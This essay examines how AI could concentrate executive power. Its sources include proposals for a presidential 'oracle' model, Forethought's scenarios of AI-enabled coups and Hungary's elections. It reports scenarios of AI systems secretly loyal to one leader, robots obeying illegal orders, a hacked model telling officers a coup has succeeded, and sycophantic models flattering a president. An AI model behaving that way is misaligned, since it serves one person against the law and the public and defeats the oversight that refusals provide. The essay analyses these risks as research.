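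Civil servants settle most questions at a low level, without the White House ever hearing of them. In the interview with Goldsmith, Rozenshtein imagines requiring them to consult an "oracle", the trained model, before they adopt any policy. An official could still disagree with the model, but the disagreement would be on record, so the model would also be a way to monitor officials.

Individual cases would probably be easier to control this way than broad policy. Rozenshtein guesses that decisions about particular people and firms, such as benefit claims and import fees, make up about 99% of what the executive does by volume. He thinks the government could already build a model that scores every asylum application, and that a president could have it set to refuse everyone or accept nearly everyone. Today, an asylum officer who thinks a policy is illegal can resign, appeal to a superior or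 talk to a journalist, but there might be no such officer if software made the decisions.

Goldsmith doubts that a model could learn what a president wants. In September 2025 the American military struck an alleged drug-smuggling boat off Venezuela twice, and Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein suspects that Trump would have approved of it if it had caused no bad publicity, and agrees that his preferences are unstable. But he argues that the model only has to represent the president better than the officials who now guess at his wishes do. He expects the model to make the most difference in obscure matters that political appointees have no time for.

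Goldsmith also pointed out that a president learns from his officials, because discussions between departments produce facts and objections he had not considered. A model trained on his past statements would not necessarily supply these. Goldsmith suggested that a sensible president would want some of the models to follow the judgement of expert cabinet members instead of his own. Rozenshtein agreed that this was possible but thought it would still strengthen the president's control. He also scaled down his claim, saying that even a 10% increase in a president's power would matter a great deal to constitutional lawyers.

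### Information flowing up to the president

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, disagrees with Rozenshtein about how AI will concentrate power. He thinks it will mostly do so by bringing information up to the president, not by sending the president's preferences down, as Rozenshtein argues. DiNapoli describes a "Presidential Model" for the president's own use. Separate AI agents, perhaps one for each department, would draw on classified and unclassified data, and the president would question them through a single interface. Company executives already use AI to test strategies, and DiNapoli expects presidents to feel pressure to do the same.

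He gives the example of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy's advisers recommended ways to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy could have used a presidential model to get another assessment of each recommendation. The model might also have given him better intelligence, since the CIA had greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island.

Officials can also resist a president more quietly by choosing what to tell him, and they sometimes hide their own failures. A president who could search the records himself would be harder to mislead and would more easily discover that an agency had not carried out an order. He could also stop listening to advisers who told him that a plan was illegal or foolish. DiNapoli warns that AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, could create an echo chamber at the top of government.

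Few existing rules would restrain such a model. Most limits on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance of Americans, and the Presidential Records Act might require the White House to keep some of the president's questions and the model's answers. Congress could require full logs as a condition of funding. DiNapoli also asks whether the Constitution allows a president to defer to a machine on decisions he is supposed to make himself.

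The two proposals could easily work together. A White House could use one system to find out which offices were ignoring its policy and the other to apply that policy automatically.

### AI workers loyal to one leader

With a cognitive proxy or a presidential model, people would still make up much of the government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers what would happen if AI replaced them. Unlike the people a ruler now depends on, AI systems could all be loyal to one person or a small group, openly or, in some scenarios, secretly. After taking power, the leader could also replace his human allies with AI.

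Forethought does not expect AI to be loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make it follow the law. But leaders have reasons to want obedient systems, and often have the authority to demand them. Developers may also find it difficult to specify when a system should disobey. In one scenario, a military facing a dangerous rival hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots that are supposed to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has clearly specified what the robots should do when the two conflict, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. A military could create this danger without automating all its forces, since some past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

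Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by a group of legal scholars, explains how human officials differ from AI systems. The law protects American officials from losing their jobs for refusing to break it, and a later president's government may prosecute those who do break it. Officials also have their own moral and political beliefs. An AI system has none of these incentives unless somebody builds in a substitute, such as a design that makes it refuse illegal orders.

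AI workers would also reduce leaks. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside government spoke up. According to Lawfare, AI systems would be designed to protect government secrets, which would encourage officials to use them for the most controversial work. AI could also carry out an illegal operation too quickly for a court to stop it.

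Forethought's full scenario requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Office work is much easier to automate. A president could therefore get an obedient benefits agency long before an obedient army, and would still depend on soldiers in a crisis like South Korea's.

Needing fewer people can make a difference even before then. Another essay in Lawfare notes that automated policing would reduce the number of officers a commander had to enlist to control a city. In China, police forces that bought facial recognition went on to hire fewer officers.

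Someone also has to maintain the systems and control access to them. Until AI can do that, its operators will have some of the leverage that palace guards had over Roman emperors. A ruler might rather bargain with 50 engineers than 50,000 officials, but each engineer would be harder to replace and could do more damage.

### The chance that somebody talks

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose n people take part in carrying out an illegal order, and each independently has a probability p of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

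P(exposure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 1% chance of exposing the order, exposure is 99% likely with 500 participants but only 18% likely with 20. Monitoring can lower each person's chance (p) by making people afraid to talk, and replacing people lowers the number of participants (n). The table shows what happens if monitoring cuts p by 90%.

| Chance that each person exposes the order | 500 participants | 20 participants |
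|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 2% |

In this example, either change makes exposure unlikely, and together they almost rule it out. A staff reduction of this size is realistic for some tasks. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video, can do what used to take 2,000. But a whole operation would still involve many other kinds of work.

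The simple formula overstates the protection that a large staff provides, because people do not decide independently. They hear the same official explanation and fear the same punishment. Suppose that half the time the government convinces everyone that the order is legal, so nobody exposes it, and half the time it convinces nobody, and each participant has a 2% chance of exposing it. The average is still 1% per person. But with 500 participants, the chance of exposure falls from 99% to about 50%, because adding participants does not help when they all believe the explanation. With 20 participants, it falls only from 18% to 17%.

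Other links between people can have the opposite effect. A leak requires only one person, but stopping an operation usually requires several, and the first open refusal may encourage others to refuse. A leader can also choose his 20 most loyal officials, each of whom may have well below a 1% chance of talking. But someone in so small a group will probably know more about the plan and find it harder to assume that somebody else will report it.

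Copies of an AI model may behave far more alike than people do. If copies of one model replace 500 officials and the model accepts a certain kind of order, all 500 copies may accept it. If the copies always act identically, a 1% chance that the model objects means a 1% chance of any objection, however many copies there are. But if the model reliably recognises the order as illegal, every copy will refuse, and the leader cannot intimidate them one at a time. The model could then provide more protection against illegal orders than 500 frightened officials would.

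However, the leader could get around a refusal by rewording the order, giving the model a false legal opinion or dividing the task into parts that each look harmless. A human official who had turned down one version of an order would be suspicious of the next, while a model that keeps no record of earlier conversations would treat it as new. Copies of the model might also behave differently if they had different instructions or information.

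An AI model can also influence the officials who remain if they all rely on it for advice. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack the AI system that most military officers consult and use it to tell them all at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Officers who would have resisted independently may all give up. Using several models from different developers would make a single failure less likely to affect everyone, provided the models did not share weaknesses.

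Exposing abuse also does not guarantee that anyone will stop it. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected the method behind Robodebt, but the government kept using it.

### Slow adoption in the US executive

AI has not yet transformed the US executive. Lawfare describes government adoption of software as slow and clumsy, and predicts that it will keep lagging behind private companies. Goldsmith said he was very sceptical that the government could build a system like the oracle within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that it could not do so across the whole executive, but thought it more feasible for separate tasks such as scoring applications.

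AI use is nevertheless growing quickly. Rozenshtein says that the number of federal uses of generative AI rose ninefold in a year, and that the Defense Department awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025. An April 2025 memorandum directed agencies to speed up their use of AI. DiNapoli reports that the military has since introduced a service called GenAI.mil and that senior Army officials have begun using AI in their decisions. This evidence does not show how much work AI has taken over, or whether any system can refuse an order.

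The clearest sign of software replacing staff may be at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. In April 2026, after losing nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024, it announced plans to automate a million hours of work a year, according to Transcend (2026). That is only about 500 full-time jobs, but an agency that has already lost so many of its staff may have to depend on software.

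A leader can also remove potential resisters without AI. Lawfare's contributors worry about several recent trends, including mass firings of inspectors general, who investigate abuses inside agencies, and the politicisation of the military's lawyers. In South Korea, a military lawyer's advice kept an army corps out of the operation. A loyalist in her position might have approved the order.

### The democratic case for obedience

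Civil servants are unelected, so an official who blocks an elected leader's lawful policy may be overruling the voters. Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why an AI-run executive would be a dictatorship if the president had won an election and the AI obeyed the law. The US Supreme Court makes a related argument for presidential control, stressing that only the president and vice-president are "elected by the entire Nation". On this view, an AI that applied the president's preferences to every decision could make government more democratic.

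Rozenshtein rejects this conclusion. He favours the view that Congress, the president and career officials together represent the public better than the president does alone, because a single election cannot settle millions of questions. He also notes that complete presidential control would cause sharp policy swings whenever the White House changed hands. He suggests that anyone who wants their own president to have this power should imagine the other party's president using it.

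Bureaucratic autonomy has not consistently protected the public. In Bihar, officials got the state to abandon a payment reform that had reduced the theft of public money. Australian officials used their discretion to obstruct the Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt. In South Korea, generals mainly used theirs to carry out the president's orders. Automating work that officials use to steal or take revenge could clearly benefit voters.

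One can reasonably distinguish illegal orders from lawful orders that officials dislike. A civil servant who secretly delays a lawful tax cut because she voted for the other party is taking a decision that belongs to elected politicians, whereas a commander who refuses to drag lawmakers out of parliament is protecting their right to decide. Many cases are less clear, and the leader's own lawyers may declare a doubtful order legal. Officials also need some freedom to question lawful policies, because an objection may prevent an expensive mistake.

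In a working democracy, a president's winning coalition consists of millions of voters, and replacing clerks with software does not change how many votes he needs. If voters can still remove him, an obedient administration gives him more power for a few years and then gives the same power to his successor. An obedient administration is much less safe if it includes the people who investigate the president, carry out court orders against him or count the votes. Forethought singles out electoral commissions as places where loyal AI would be especially dangerous.

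## Elections when the incumbent controls a capable state

An incumbent can improve its chances of winning an election without falsifying the count. A government that knows who draws a pension, who runs a farm and who owes tax can use that information to win votes or make trouble for rivals. If such advantages are large, countries with more capable states should change their rulers less often. Political scientists have tested this prediction on many countries, almost entirely with data from before modern AI.

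### Capacity and survival across countries

Slater and Fenner (2011), in *State Power and Staying Power*, argue that the state does more than parties, elections or parliaments to keep authoritarian regimes in power. Rulers use it to coerce rivals, raise revenue, register citizens and make people dependent on them. Slater and Fenner also distinguish durability from duration, since a regime that has never faced a serious crisis may have lasted a long time without being strong.

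Van Ham and Seim (2017) studied 460 elections in 110 authoritarian regimes between 1974 and 2012. Incumbents lost less often where the state was more capable, but when they did lose, democratic change was more likely to follow in a capable state than in a weak one. Van Ham and Seim reason that a weak state is bad at rigging votes, buying off elites and repressing opponents, so its rulers lose power more easily, but the winners then inherit a government that cannot deliver what they promised.

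In *Elections and Democratization*, Kräuchi and Lührmann (2017) name Russia, Singapore and Malaysia as countries where incumbents used state capacity to prevent defeat. The next year, Malaysia's governing coalition lost a national election for the first time since independence.

Strong states may also manipulate elections more quietly. *How State Capacity Helps Autocrats win Elections* (Seeberg 2019) finds that autocrats who firmly control their territory are more likely to win by large majorities. They can rely on local officials to bias the media or obstruct election monitors. Their elections also tend to be less violent, so a lack of violence does not show that an election was fair.

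*The Double-Edged Sword* (Andersson and Teorell, 2025) argues that a stronger state keeps an autocrat in office longer but makes the regime more likely to give way to democracy. Rivals within the elite who cannot expect to remove the ruler by force have more reason to support free elections. South Korea's military-backed government, for example, ran a very capable state but conceded direct presidential elections in 1987 after mass protests. Its candidate then won because the opposition vote was split. The International Political Science Association's special issue *State capacity, elections and the resilience of authoritarian rule* (2018) includes a study of South Korea titled "High capacity, low resilience".

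Researchers disagree about the political effects of state capacity. In a dissertation, Kuthy finds that capacity makes authoritarian regimes more stable and democratic transitions less likely, but helps new democracies survive after a transition.

### Why the correlation misleads

Rulers who last longer have more time to build state capacity. Suppose two rulers take over equally weak states, and each opens one tax office a year. If a coup removes one after five years and the other rules for 30, the first will have opened five offices and the second 30. The difference comes only from their time in office, but a researcher might conclude from it that tax offices keep rulers in power.

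Van Ham and Seim reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself over time. But an economic boom, for example, could still both pay for more officials and make voters happier with the government.

A revolution can produce both a strong state and a long-lived regime. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, count twenty revolutionary autocracies since 1900 and report that 71% of revolutionary regimes survived thirty years or more, compared with 19% of other authoritarian regimes. Revolutions often greatly expand the state, but they also destroy old elites who might have led an opposition. State capacity could be a by-product of the revolution rather than the main reason the regime lasted.

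Measuring the state separately from the ruling party is difficult because the two can be entangled, as Hanson (2018) warns in *State Capacity and the Resilience of Electoral Authoritarianism*. If the same person runs the village office and the village party branch, researchers cannot easily tell which job helped the regime survive.

According to *Democracy and State Capacity* (2008), becoming more democratic reduces administrative capacity in very undemocratic countries, makes no difference in the middle of the range and strongly increases capacity in countries that are already quite democratic. So good administration and stable democracy probably go together partly because democracy improves administration.

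### Capable states also protect democracies

Most of the recent democratic breakdowns have come from elected leaders who gradually weakened the institutions around them. Kelemen and Knutsen (2026), in *State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience*, summarise a study by Andersen, Knutsen and Skaaning that used data going back to 1789 to examine what prevents such breakdowns. Democracies with high administrative capacity were less likely to break down in this way. Coercive capacity, measured by control of territory and soldiers per head, made no clear difference. Neither kind of capacity protected democracies against coups and other threats from outside the government.

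One likely reason is that officials hired on merit owe the incumbent less and can more safely refuse improper orders. Weak states may also create demand for authoritarian leaders. *Why Strongmen Win in Weak States* (Foa 2021) argues that Rodrigo Duterte, Vladimir Putin and Narendra Modi all drew support by promising to restore public order and state authority.

However, Andersen and his co-authors measured administrative capacity by merit-based appointments, impartial officials, low corruption and predictable law enforcement. These partly describe an administration that an incumbent cannot bend to his purposes, so it is unsurprising that countries that score higher on them resist takeovers from within. The result is much weaker evidence about a state that becomes more powerful while remaining partisan.

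That limits how far the finding applies to AI. Software can help a government collect more tax and find more people without making its appointments fairer. If software replaces independent officials, the state could become more capable by Hanson and Sigman's definition but less capable by Andersen's.

### How administration becomes electoral advantage

Better services can win votes honestly, but the advantage is no longer earned when the government chooses the recipients or timing of help to win votes. Suppose it has €80 million to hand out before an election with 8 million voters. Shared equally, that is €10 each, which few people would notice. If tax, benefit and address records let it pick out 200,000 undecided voters in close districts, it can give each €400. Linked records and a predictive model would make these voters easy to select, and the government could present the payment as help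 for renters with young children.

People who depend on the state also have more to lose by opposing it. In CDDRL's *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism* (2026), the political scientist Lucan Way argues that economic dependence weakens opposition parties, civil society and independent business. For example, a builder who relies on public contracts is unlikely to fund the opposition. According to an essay on the Southeast Asia website New Mandala, strong states in the region can use courts or security forces against electoral opponents and can also deliver broadly shared growth. This makes it hard to tell how much of the governing party's success in Singapore, the essay's main example, is due to entrenchment.

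Selective investigation works partly through timing. A tax audit that begins six weeks before polling day can damage a candidate even if the inspectors eventually find nothing.

An incumbent can make it harder for eligible people to vote while appearing to clean up the voter roll. Software can compare the roll with death and change-of-address records to identify people who should be removed. If it wrongly flags 1% of 8 million voters, 80,000 people may have to prove that they are eligible. Renters who move often will probably be overrepresented among them. An incumbent who knows that such renters mostly vote for the opposition has little reason to tighten the matching rules.

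Detailed records also help a government draw electoral districts, but a map drawn to win the most seats can lose them after a small shift in votes. Suppose the incumbent has 5,200 supporters among 10,000 voters. If the map spreads them evenly over ten districts of 1,000, the incumbent wins all ten with 520 votes in each. If 30 supporters in each district then switch sides, the incumbent loses all ten. Conceding a few districts would have made the others safer.

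### Hungary's 2022 campaign

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed Hungary from 2010 and held a two-thirds majority in parliament for most of that time. Human Rights Watch's *Trapped in a Web* (2022) documents how the government used state records in that year's election campaign.

In December 2020 the Hungarian government opened a website where people registered for a Covid-19 vaccine and could agree to further contact. The resulting email list covered about 6.5 million voters. Human Rights Watch reviewed 16 emails sent to the list in 2021, and 14 of them gave information about vaccination. In January 2022 the government began sending mostly political messages, starting with a summary of tax cuts and extra money for pensioners and families. In February, as Russia invaded Ukraine, it told recipients that the opposition wanted to send Hungarian soldiers to Ukraine, which Human Rights Watch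 calls a misrepresentation.

Hungary's tax authority sent families who had applied for a tax benefit a letter signed by Orbán. It attacked the record of an earlier government whose former leader was now in the opposition. Two days before the election, the Chamber of Agriculture, which many businesses have to join, emailed a member a letter from Orbán containing Fidesz's campaign themes. Opposition parties also ran data operations, but they had to build their lists from petitions, street canvassing and social media.

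The institutions that should have stopped this did little. The election commission ruled that the February email was ordinary government communication. The Supreme Court disagreed, but the Constitutional Court annulled its decision six days later. The data protection authority saw no problem with the vaccine list because people had consented to "subsequent contact". It warned the Chamber of Agriculture for breaking the law, but only after an email had gone out and drawn a complaint.

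Hungary's oversight bodies were stricter with the opposition. From 2010 to July 2022 a former Fidesz legislator ran the State Audit Office, which found irregularities mainly in opposition parties' finances. The data protection authority investigated a journalist who had reported on the government's use of spyware and had himself been targeted with it. It dropped the case after four months.

Fidesz kept its own database of voters, known as the Kubatov list after the party's director. According to Hungarian news reports, canvassers marked people in it as supporters, opponents or undecided, and by 2022 were using it on tablets as they went door to door. Fidesz calls it a legal register of sympathisers. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether it included data from state records. In 2020 a voter won a lawsuit against Fidesz over campaign emails that he says were sent to an address he normally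 used only for the government's online services.

The government denied misusing personal data. Human Rights Watch interviewed only nine people whose data had been misused by campaigns, and did not suggest that the misuse decided the election. Fidesz, which also dominated the media and outspent the opposition, won by about 20 percentage points. The evidence shows that the government used public records for party purposes, but not how many votes this won.

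None of this required AI. The government could send the same email to everyone on the vaccine list. It could now use a language model to tailor each email to the recipient's pension, children or business. With access to enough records, a model could also estimate who supports the opposition without canvassing. Nobody has shown that Hungary's government used AI in either way.

### The defeat of April 2026

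Before the next election, the Fidesz-led parliament redrew more than a third of the 106 single-member districts. Population changes required some revision, but many people interviewed by international observers thought the new map favoured Fidesz. Parliament had also removed campaign spending limits. The main challenger, Péter Magyar's new party Tisza, had no vote on the election commission because a 2022 amendment had taken voting rights from delegates of parties without a parliamentary group.

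ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from Europe's main election-monitoring body, reports that the government again used contact details from public programmes to send messages that echoed Fidesz. During the campaign, the government publicised an extra monthly pension payment and larger student scholarships. Fidesz and Orbán's official Facebook page posted AI-generated videos. One showed a little girl asking after her father, and then his execution in a war. ODIHR also received credible reports of pressure on Roma and other vulnerable voters, linked to public jobs and social services. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) had warned of similar local pressure four months earlier.

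Fidesz lost heavily anyway. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) gives Tisza 53.2% of the vote and Fidesz 38.6%, with a record turnout of almost 80%. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, six more than Fidesz had won in 2022 with 54.1% of the vote. Even if the new districts helped Fidesz at the margin, the electoral system still rewarded whichever party finished well ahead.

Voters were worried about prices, corruption and public services. Magyar had been a Fidesz insider until two years earlier, and several opposition parties stood aside to avoid splitting the vote. Fidesz had also outspent the opposition on Facebook advertising in 2022, but it lost that advantage when Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the European Union. Accounts associated with Fidesz still repeatedly got around the ban on Facebook.

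The incumbent's advantages may still have helped Fidesz, even though it lost. If they moved five voters in every hundred from Tisza to Fidesz, they cut Tisza's winning margin from 24.6 points to 14.6. The same shift would have turned a nine-point defeat for Fidesz into a one-point victory. Advantages of this size entrench a government by protecting it when it is moderately unpopular, but they fall well short of lock-in because a very unpopular government still loses.

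State capacity also helped bring about the change of government. ODIHR found the preparations efficient and professional, and the people it interviewed trusted the register of voters living in Hungary. Its observers assessed voting positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited, and almost every count they watched went well. They had serious concerns about the register of postal voters, but the margin was too large for these to affect the outcome. A less competent election administration might have produced a muddled result that Orbán could dispute.

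### Who inherits the apparatus

A successor may use whatever an incumbent builds. *Hungary 2022* (Magyar and Madlovics, 2022) describes how laws that had needed a simple majority came to require two-thirds, which would have prevented an opposition government with a narrow majority from changing them. (Bálint Magyar, the researcher cited here, is not Péter Magyar, the leader of Tisza.) Under strict proportionality, Tisza's votes would have brought it about 106 seats, enough to govern but well short of the 133 needed for two-thirds. The electoral system that Fidesz adopted in 2011 gave Tisza the additional seats it needed. As Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) points out, the new government can now amend the constitution that Orbán rewrote.

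An incumbent who expects this should want limits on the state's powers while still in office. Suppose a government is deciding whether to forbid political use of tax records. It would gain G from using them while it held power, and lose L if its rivals won and used them against it. If p is its chance of losing, it should prefer the ban when:

pL > (1 − p)G

Suppose a government gains 1 unit from having the advantage and loses 3 from being the target. If it has a 40% chance of losing power, it should support the ban, because without one its expected loss is 1.2 and its expected gain only 0.6. But using the records may itself make defeat less likely. If it cuts the chance of losing to 10%, the expected loss falls to 0.3 and the expected gain rises to 0.9, so the government should oppose the ban. The prospect of losing power therefore restrains an incumbent least when the tool is good at keeping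 it in power.

The calculation also depends on a ban binding the next government, which is doubtful if that government can repeal it. It applies better to a party that expects to compete for decades than to a leader who cares only about the next few years.

The prospect of a successor reading the records of how a system was used discourages a government from abusing it, but once abuse has occurred, that prospect gives the people responsible a reason to avoid losing by almost any means. A government that has searched its rivals' tax files must expect a new minister to read the search logs, as Australia's change of government opened the files on Robodebt. This suggests that restraint is much easier to achieve early than late, though this is an inference from incentives, not a measured effect.

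Orbán's behaviour fits only part of this argument. He had used the state for party advantage for sixteen years, and he had emergency powers to rule by decree until at least mid-May. Some Hungarians feared he would misuse those powers after the vote, but he conceded the same night. RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban* quotes him calling the result "painful for us, but clear". He may have thought he had little to fear from his successors, or seen no realistic way to stay in power.

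New rulers may also keep the authoritarian institutions they inherit. Wahman argues in *The Resilience of Competitive Authoritarian Regimes* that parties that defeat such incumbents often have clear incentives to do so, and that a change of government is therefore a poor test of democracy. A party with 71% of the seats might reasonably expect to benefit from those institutions for some time. Its supporters would be wise to judge it partly by whether it gives them up.

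### Signs that elections no longer threaten the incumbent

Biased media, misuse of public money and a partisan election commission show that a contest is unfair, but Hungary had all of these and its government still lost. Better signs that an incumbent cannot be voted out would be obstacles to what the opposition party Tisza did. Its leader, Péter Magyar, left the ruling camp, built a national party within two years, got candidates onto the ballot in every district and campaigned freely. If the authorities routinely disqualify or jail any challenger who becomes popular, voters have no way to remove an unpopular incumbent. Surveillance that identified disloyal insiders before they could leave would have a similar effect and be harder to see.

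The count matters just as much. Elections can probably no longer remove a government if parties and observers have lost the ability to compare the official result with what happened at individual polling stations. Hungary's law does not provide for non-partisan domestic observers, which is a weakness even though the 2026 count went well.

Another sign is that the incumbent can lose an election without losing any power. A government might let the opposition win cities and then take away the cities' money, or transfer important decisions to officials whom the next parliament cannot replace. There were hints of this in Hungary. In February 2026 a decree effectively blocked several court cases against the government over the taxation of opposition-led municipalities. Seven members of the election commission also have terms that run until 2031.

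Researchers could also track how much a government's electoral chances depend on its record. If it still loses seats in local and national elections after a recession or a scandal, voters retain some control over it. They have probably lost that control if its support collapses in reliable polls but it keeps its seats. Reliable polls are difficult to get where people are afraid, so the incumbent's effort to win votes may be a useful clue. Fidesz's late pension payments, letters and billboards would have made little sense if it had been certain of winning. But some secure rulers campaign hard for show, so a lack of effort is more informative than intense campaigning.

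## How long an entrenched government could last

A government that voters can no longer remove can still fall to a coup, a popular uprising or a foreign invasion. To keep a government in power permanently, AI would have to make all of these unlikely. Most arguments that it could do so assume AI systems that can replace nearly all human work, which current systems cannot do.

### How autocracies have ended

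In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) list the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. They define a regime by the written or unwritten rules that determine which group its leaders come from. A regime can therefore outlive its leader, as Egypt's did when Hosni Mubarak replaced the assassinated Anwar Sadat. One autocracy can also replace another, as when clerics took over from the Shah of Iran in 1979.

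The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes had about a 13% chance of failing in any year, and monarchies about 2%. Individual dictators lost office after seven years on average, but about half the time the regime carried on without them. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so the fall of an entrenched incumbent often does little to make power more contestable.

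About a third of autocracies end in a coup and about a quarter in an election, according to *Paths to Power*, Majalla's review of a later book by the same three researchers. The main dangers change over time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, report that coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than a tenth in the decade to 2012. The share who fell to revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%. Even a ruler fully protected against coups would therefore still have been at risk from revolts.

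These figures depend on what counts as a new regime. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) cover more than 1,900 regimes of every type since 1789 and count smaller changes as a new regime. They divide Iran's monarchy of 1925 to 1979 into three regimes, where Geddes and colleagues count one. They also find that rulers guided many of the changes, so the end of a regime is not always a defeat for the incumbent.

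Regime breakdowns come in waves. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of regimes broke down in a typical year, but about 20% did in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe. An average taken from quiet decades would therefore underestimate a government's risk of breakdown.

### The arithmetic of survival

If a government has the same chance h of losing power every year, its chance of lasting T years is:

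P(survival) = (1 − h)ᵀ

A median life of 14 years corresponds to a yearly chance of about 5%. The table shows what happens as that chance falls.

| Yearly chance of losing power | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 200 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | less than 0.01% | practically zero |
| 2% | 36% | 2% | practically zero |
| 0.5% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A government with a 0.5% yearly chance of losing power would seem permanent to most people living under it, but it would probably be gone within 200 years. Lock-in requires the yearly chance to stay much closer to zero.

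A few very old autocracies do not show that anyone has achieved this. Suppose half of all regimes have a 1% yearly chance of falling and half have a 9% chance, for an average of 5%. About 31% of regimes will last 50 years, almost all of them from the half with the 1% chance. If every regime had a 5% chance, only about 8% would last that long.

Current AI could plausibly lower the yearly chance that a regime loses power, by making surveillance cheaper or helping rulers spot disloyal officials, but nobody has measured by how much. If it cut the chance from 5% to 4%, the proportion of regimes lasting 50 years would rise from 8% to 13%. That would mean many more years of bad government for the people living under them, but it would be far from lock-in.

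### Caplan's totalitarian dilemma

In 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a totalitarian government could last indefinitely. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he points out that the best-known ones did not last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in military defeat after 12 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or these cases were just luck.

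Caplan thinks succession was the weak point, because a new leader may not believe in the system he inherits. A regime could try to raise its future leaders in ignorance of the outside world, but while freer countries exist, it has to let these people learn from them or fall dangerously behind. Caplan therefore fears any technology that helps solve the succession problem, and any political movement towards world government, which would leave no freer country to compare with. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that a world of separate governments would have the same effect if they were all totalitarian.

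Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. He also warned that fear of other catastrophes could become the excuse for creating a world government.

Joseph Torigian, a scholar of Soviet and Chinese politics, agrees that the successions after Stalin and Mao produced more reform-minded leaders. But *A Hard Act to Follow* (Torigian 2023) disputes the usual account of how Nikita Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping won, and his book attributes the outcomes of these power struggles to prestige, manipulation and coercion. If he is right, the demand for reform did not decide who won, and a hardliner with better connections might have won instead. Succession gives a regime a chance to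 change, but not necessarily toward reform.

### How AI could preserve a government's goals

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any goal for millions of years. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

The argument begins with how a government could preserve its founders' goals. A written constitution becomes ambiguous as the world changes, and the people who wrote it eventually die. An AGI that had learned the founders' views in detail could predict what they would have wanted in situations they never imagined.

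Computers could preserve this AGI almost perfectly by correcting errors. Suppose a computer stores three copies of each piece of data, each with a 1% chance of damage, and uses the value that most copies share. The result will be wrong only if at least two copies fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001%. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep some of them on other continents.

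The institution then has to act on the goal faithfully. AI systems might change their values as they learn about the world, as people do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting them to a tested state and having fresh copies supervise the experienced ones. For difficult decisions, the institution could brief many copies in different ways and take a majority vote. If some argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could prevent them from considering it. In the extreme case, it could ban philosophy or stop technological progress.

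The researchers acknowledge that this is the least certain part of the case. Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system a goal and be sure the system will keep it, which is known as the alignment problem. The researchers think solving an easier version would be enough for lock-in. The AI would not have to be smarter than people, and it could be slow and expensive to check, because a government that dominated the world could forbid everyone else from using faster, less reliable systems.

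The final step, preventing disruption, depends on that assumed dominance. An institution with uncontested military and economic power could keep spare copies of everything it needed around the world and survive a volcanic winter on nuclear energy. It could also assign an AI system to watch each person. According to the researchers, computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person all year would cost about $88,000, far more than most people produce. But the price of computation has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade, and at that rate the cost would be about $2,400 after 20 years.

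They doubt that such complete surveillance would be necessary, because the institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. It could also do enormous harm without lasting for millions of years, since even 200 years is about eight generations.

### What AI would have to remove

The same researchers list four reasons why governments have not been this stable in the past. The most obvious is foreign intervention. The Spanish and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire, and the arrival of an American fleet in 1853 pushed Japan to rearm with guns, which it had almost given up. A strong enough army could prevent an invasion, but it would not stop citizens from hearing that people live better elsewhere. AI could therefore remove the foreign threat only by helping one government dominate the world or helping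 several form a permanent union.

Governments can also end because rulers age and die. To prevent this, AI would have to extend rulers' lives through better medicine or govern on their behalf after they died. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Sandberg and Caplan could both be right, though their views seem to conflict.

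Removing one cause of political change prolongs a ruler's time in power much more when the other causes are already rare. Suppose a dictator has a 10% chance of being overthrown each year and a 2% chance of dying. He would rule for about 8 years on average, and abolishing death would raise this only to 10. If AI had already cut the yearly chance of overthrow to 0.1%, he would rule for about 48 years on average, and abolishing death would raise this to 1,000.

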